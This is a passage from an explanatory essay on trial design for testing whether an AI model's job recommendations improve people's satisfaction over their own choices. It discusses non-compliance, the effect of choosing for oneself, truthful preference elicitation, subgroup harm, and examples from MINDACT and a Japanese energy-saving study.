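Some people would still refuse the job they draw. Suppose 100 people draw the model's choice but only 60 take it, while everyone who draws their own choice takes it. If the first group is more satisfied by an average of 0.3, the average gain for those willing to switch is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, provided that the draw itself didn't affect the satisfaction of the 40 who refused. This result doesn't show how those 40 would have fared in the job the model chose. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*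 (2026) develops this method for trials that record people's preferences first.

### The effect of choosing for oneself

People may be happier with a job simply because they chose it. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008) combined eight trials of treatments for conditions such as back pain, with 1,594 patients in total. Patients who happened to get the treatment they preferred did 0.15 standard deviations better than those who didn't, though this could have been chance. That difference would equal 0.3 points on the satisfaction scale. If the model's choices were better by 0.5 points, the trial might therefore show a gain of only 0.2, and researchers would need about six times as many people to detect it as to detect the full 0.5.

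The patients' results could mean that they were pleased to get what they wanted, or that they knew which treatment would suit them. Researchers can learn more by adding a group that chooses. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes a design that first randomises people either to choose an option or to have one assigned. If Ruth and people like her were equally satisfied with their preferred job whether they chose it or got it by lottery, the act of choosing would seem to matter little.

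That comparison doesn't measure the disappointment of people who get the job they didn't want. Researchers could ask beforehand how much each person would mind, then see whether the model's choices do worse among those who would mind most. Disappointment is a real drawback of overruling someone, but it isn't evidence that the model picked the wrong job.

People must also state their real choice. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) points out that stated and true preferences can differ, and someone who expected researchers to do the opposite of what she asked would have a reason to lie. A lottery between her choice and a model's recorded choice removes that reason, because naming the job she really wants always gives her the best chance of getting it.

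### Harm behind a good average

An average gain of half a point could come from 80 people in every 100 gaining 1 point while the other 20 lose 1.5. In a trial with 251 people in each group, about 50 people per group would be the kind who lose. That is enough to detect a loss that large, but only if researchers knew who those people were.

In MINDACT, an analysis of women with the most common type of breast cancer suggested that the benefit of chemotherapy depended on age. Among women of 50 or younger, 93.6 percent of those assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant spread after eight years, compared with 88.6 percent of those who weren't. Among women over 50, the figures were almost the same (90.2 and 90.0 percent). Piccart and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the trial was too small to test it properly.

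Before the trial starts, researchers should name the groups most at risk, such as people with unusual values if the model drifts towards the average. They should also compare the share of very low ratings among people who followed the model with the share among people who followed their own choice. If 12 percent of those who followed the model rated their lives below 3, compared with 5 percent of those who followed their own choice, a higher average rating would not make the model safe to follow.

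A trial could also show who should choose for themselves. Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing Who Chooses*, randomly assigned Japanese households to join an energy-saving scheme, stay out of it or decide for themselves. They used the results to work out the best rule for assigning households by their characteristics. It put 31 percent in the scheme, kept 24 percent out and let 45 percent decide. The expected benefit was 42 percent higher than under the best rule that gave nobody a choice.

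The electricity study measured the benefit to society from saving electricity, minus the cost of running the scheme. A household could therefore be right about its own interests and still make what counted as the wrong choice. A similar rule for job advice would have to measure each person's own wellbeing. It might recommend the model's choice to people who misjudge their sleep, but leave the decision to those whose reasons the model tends to miss.
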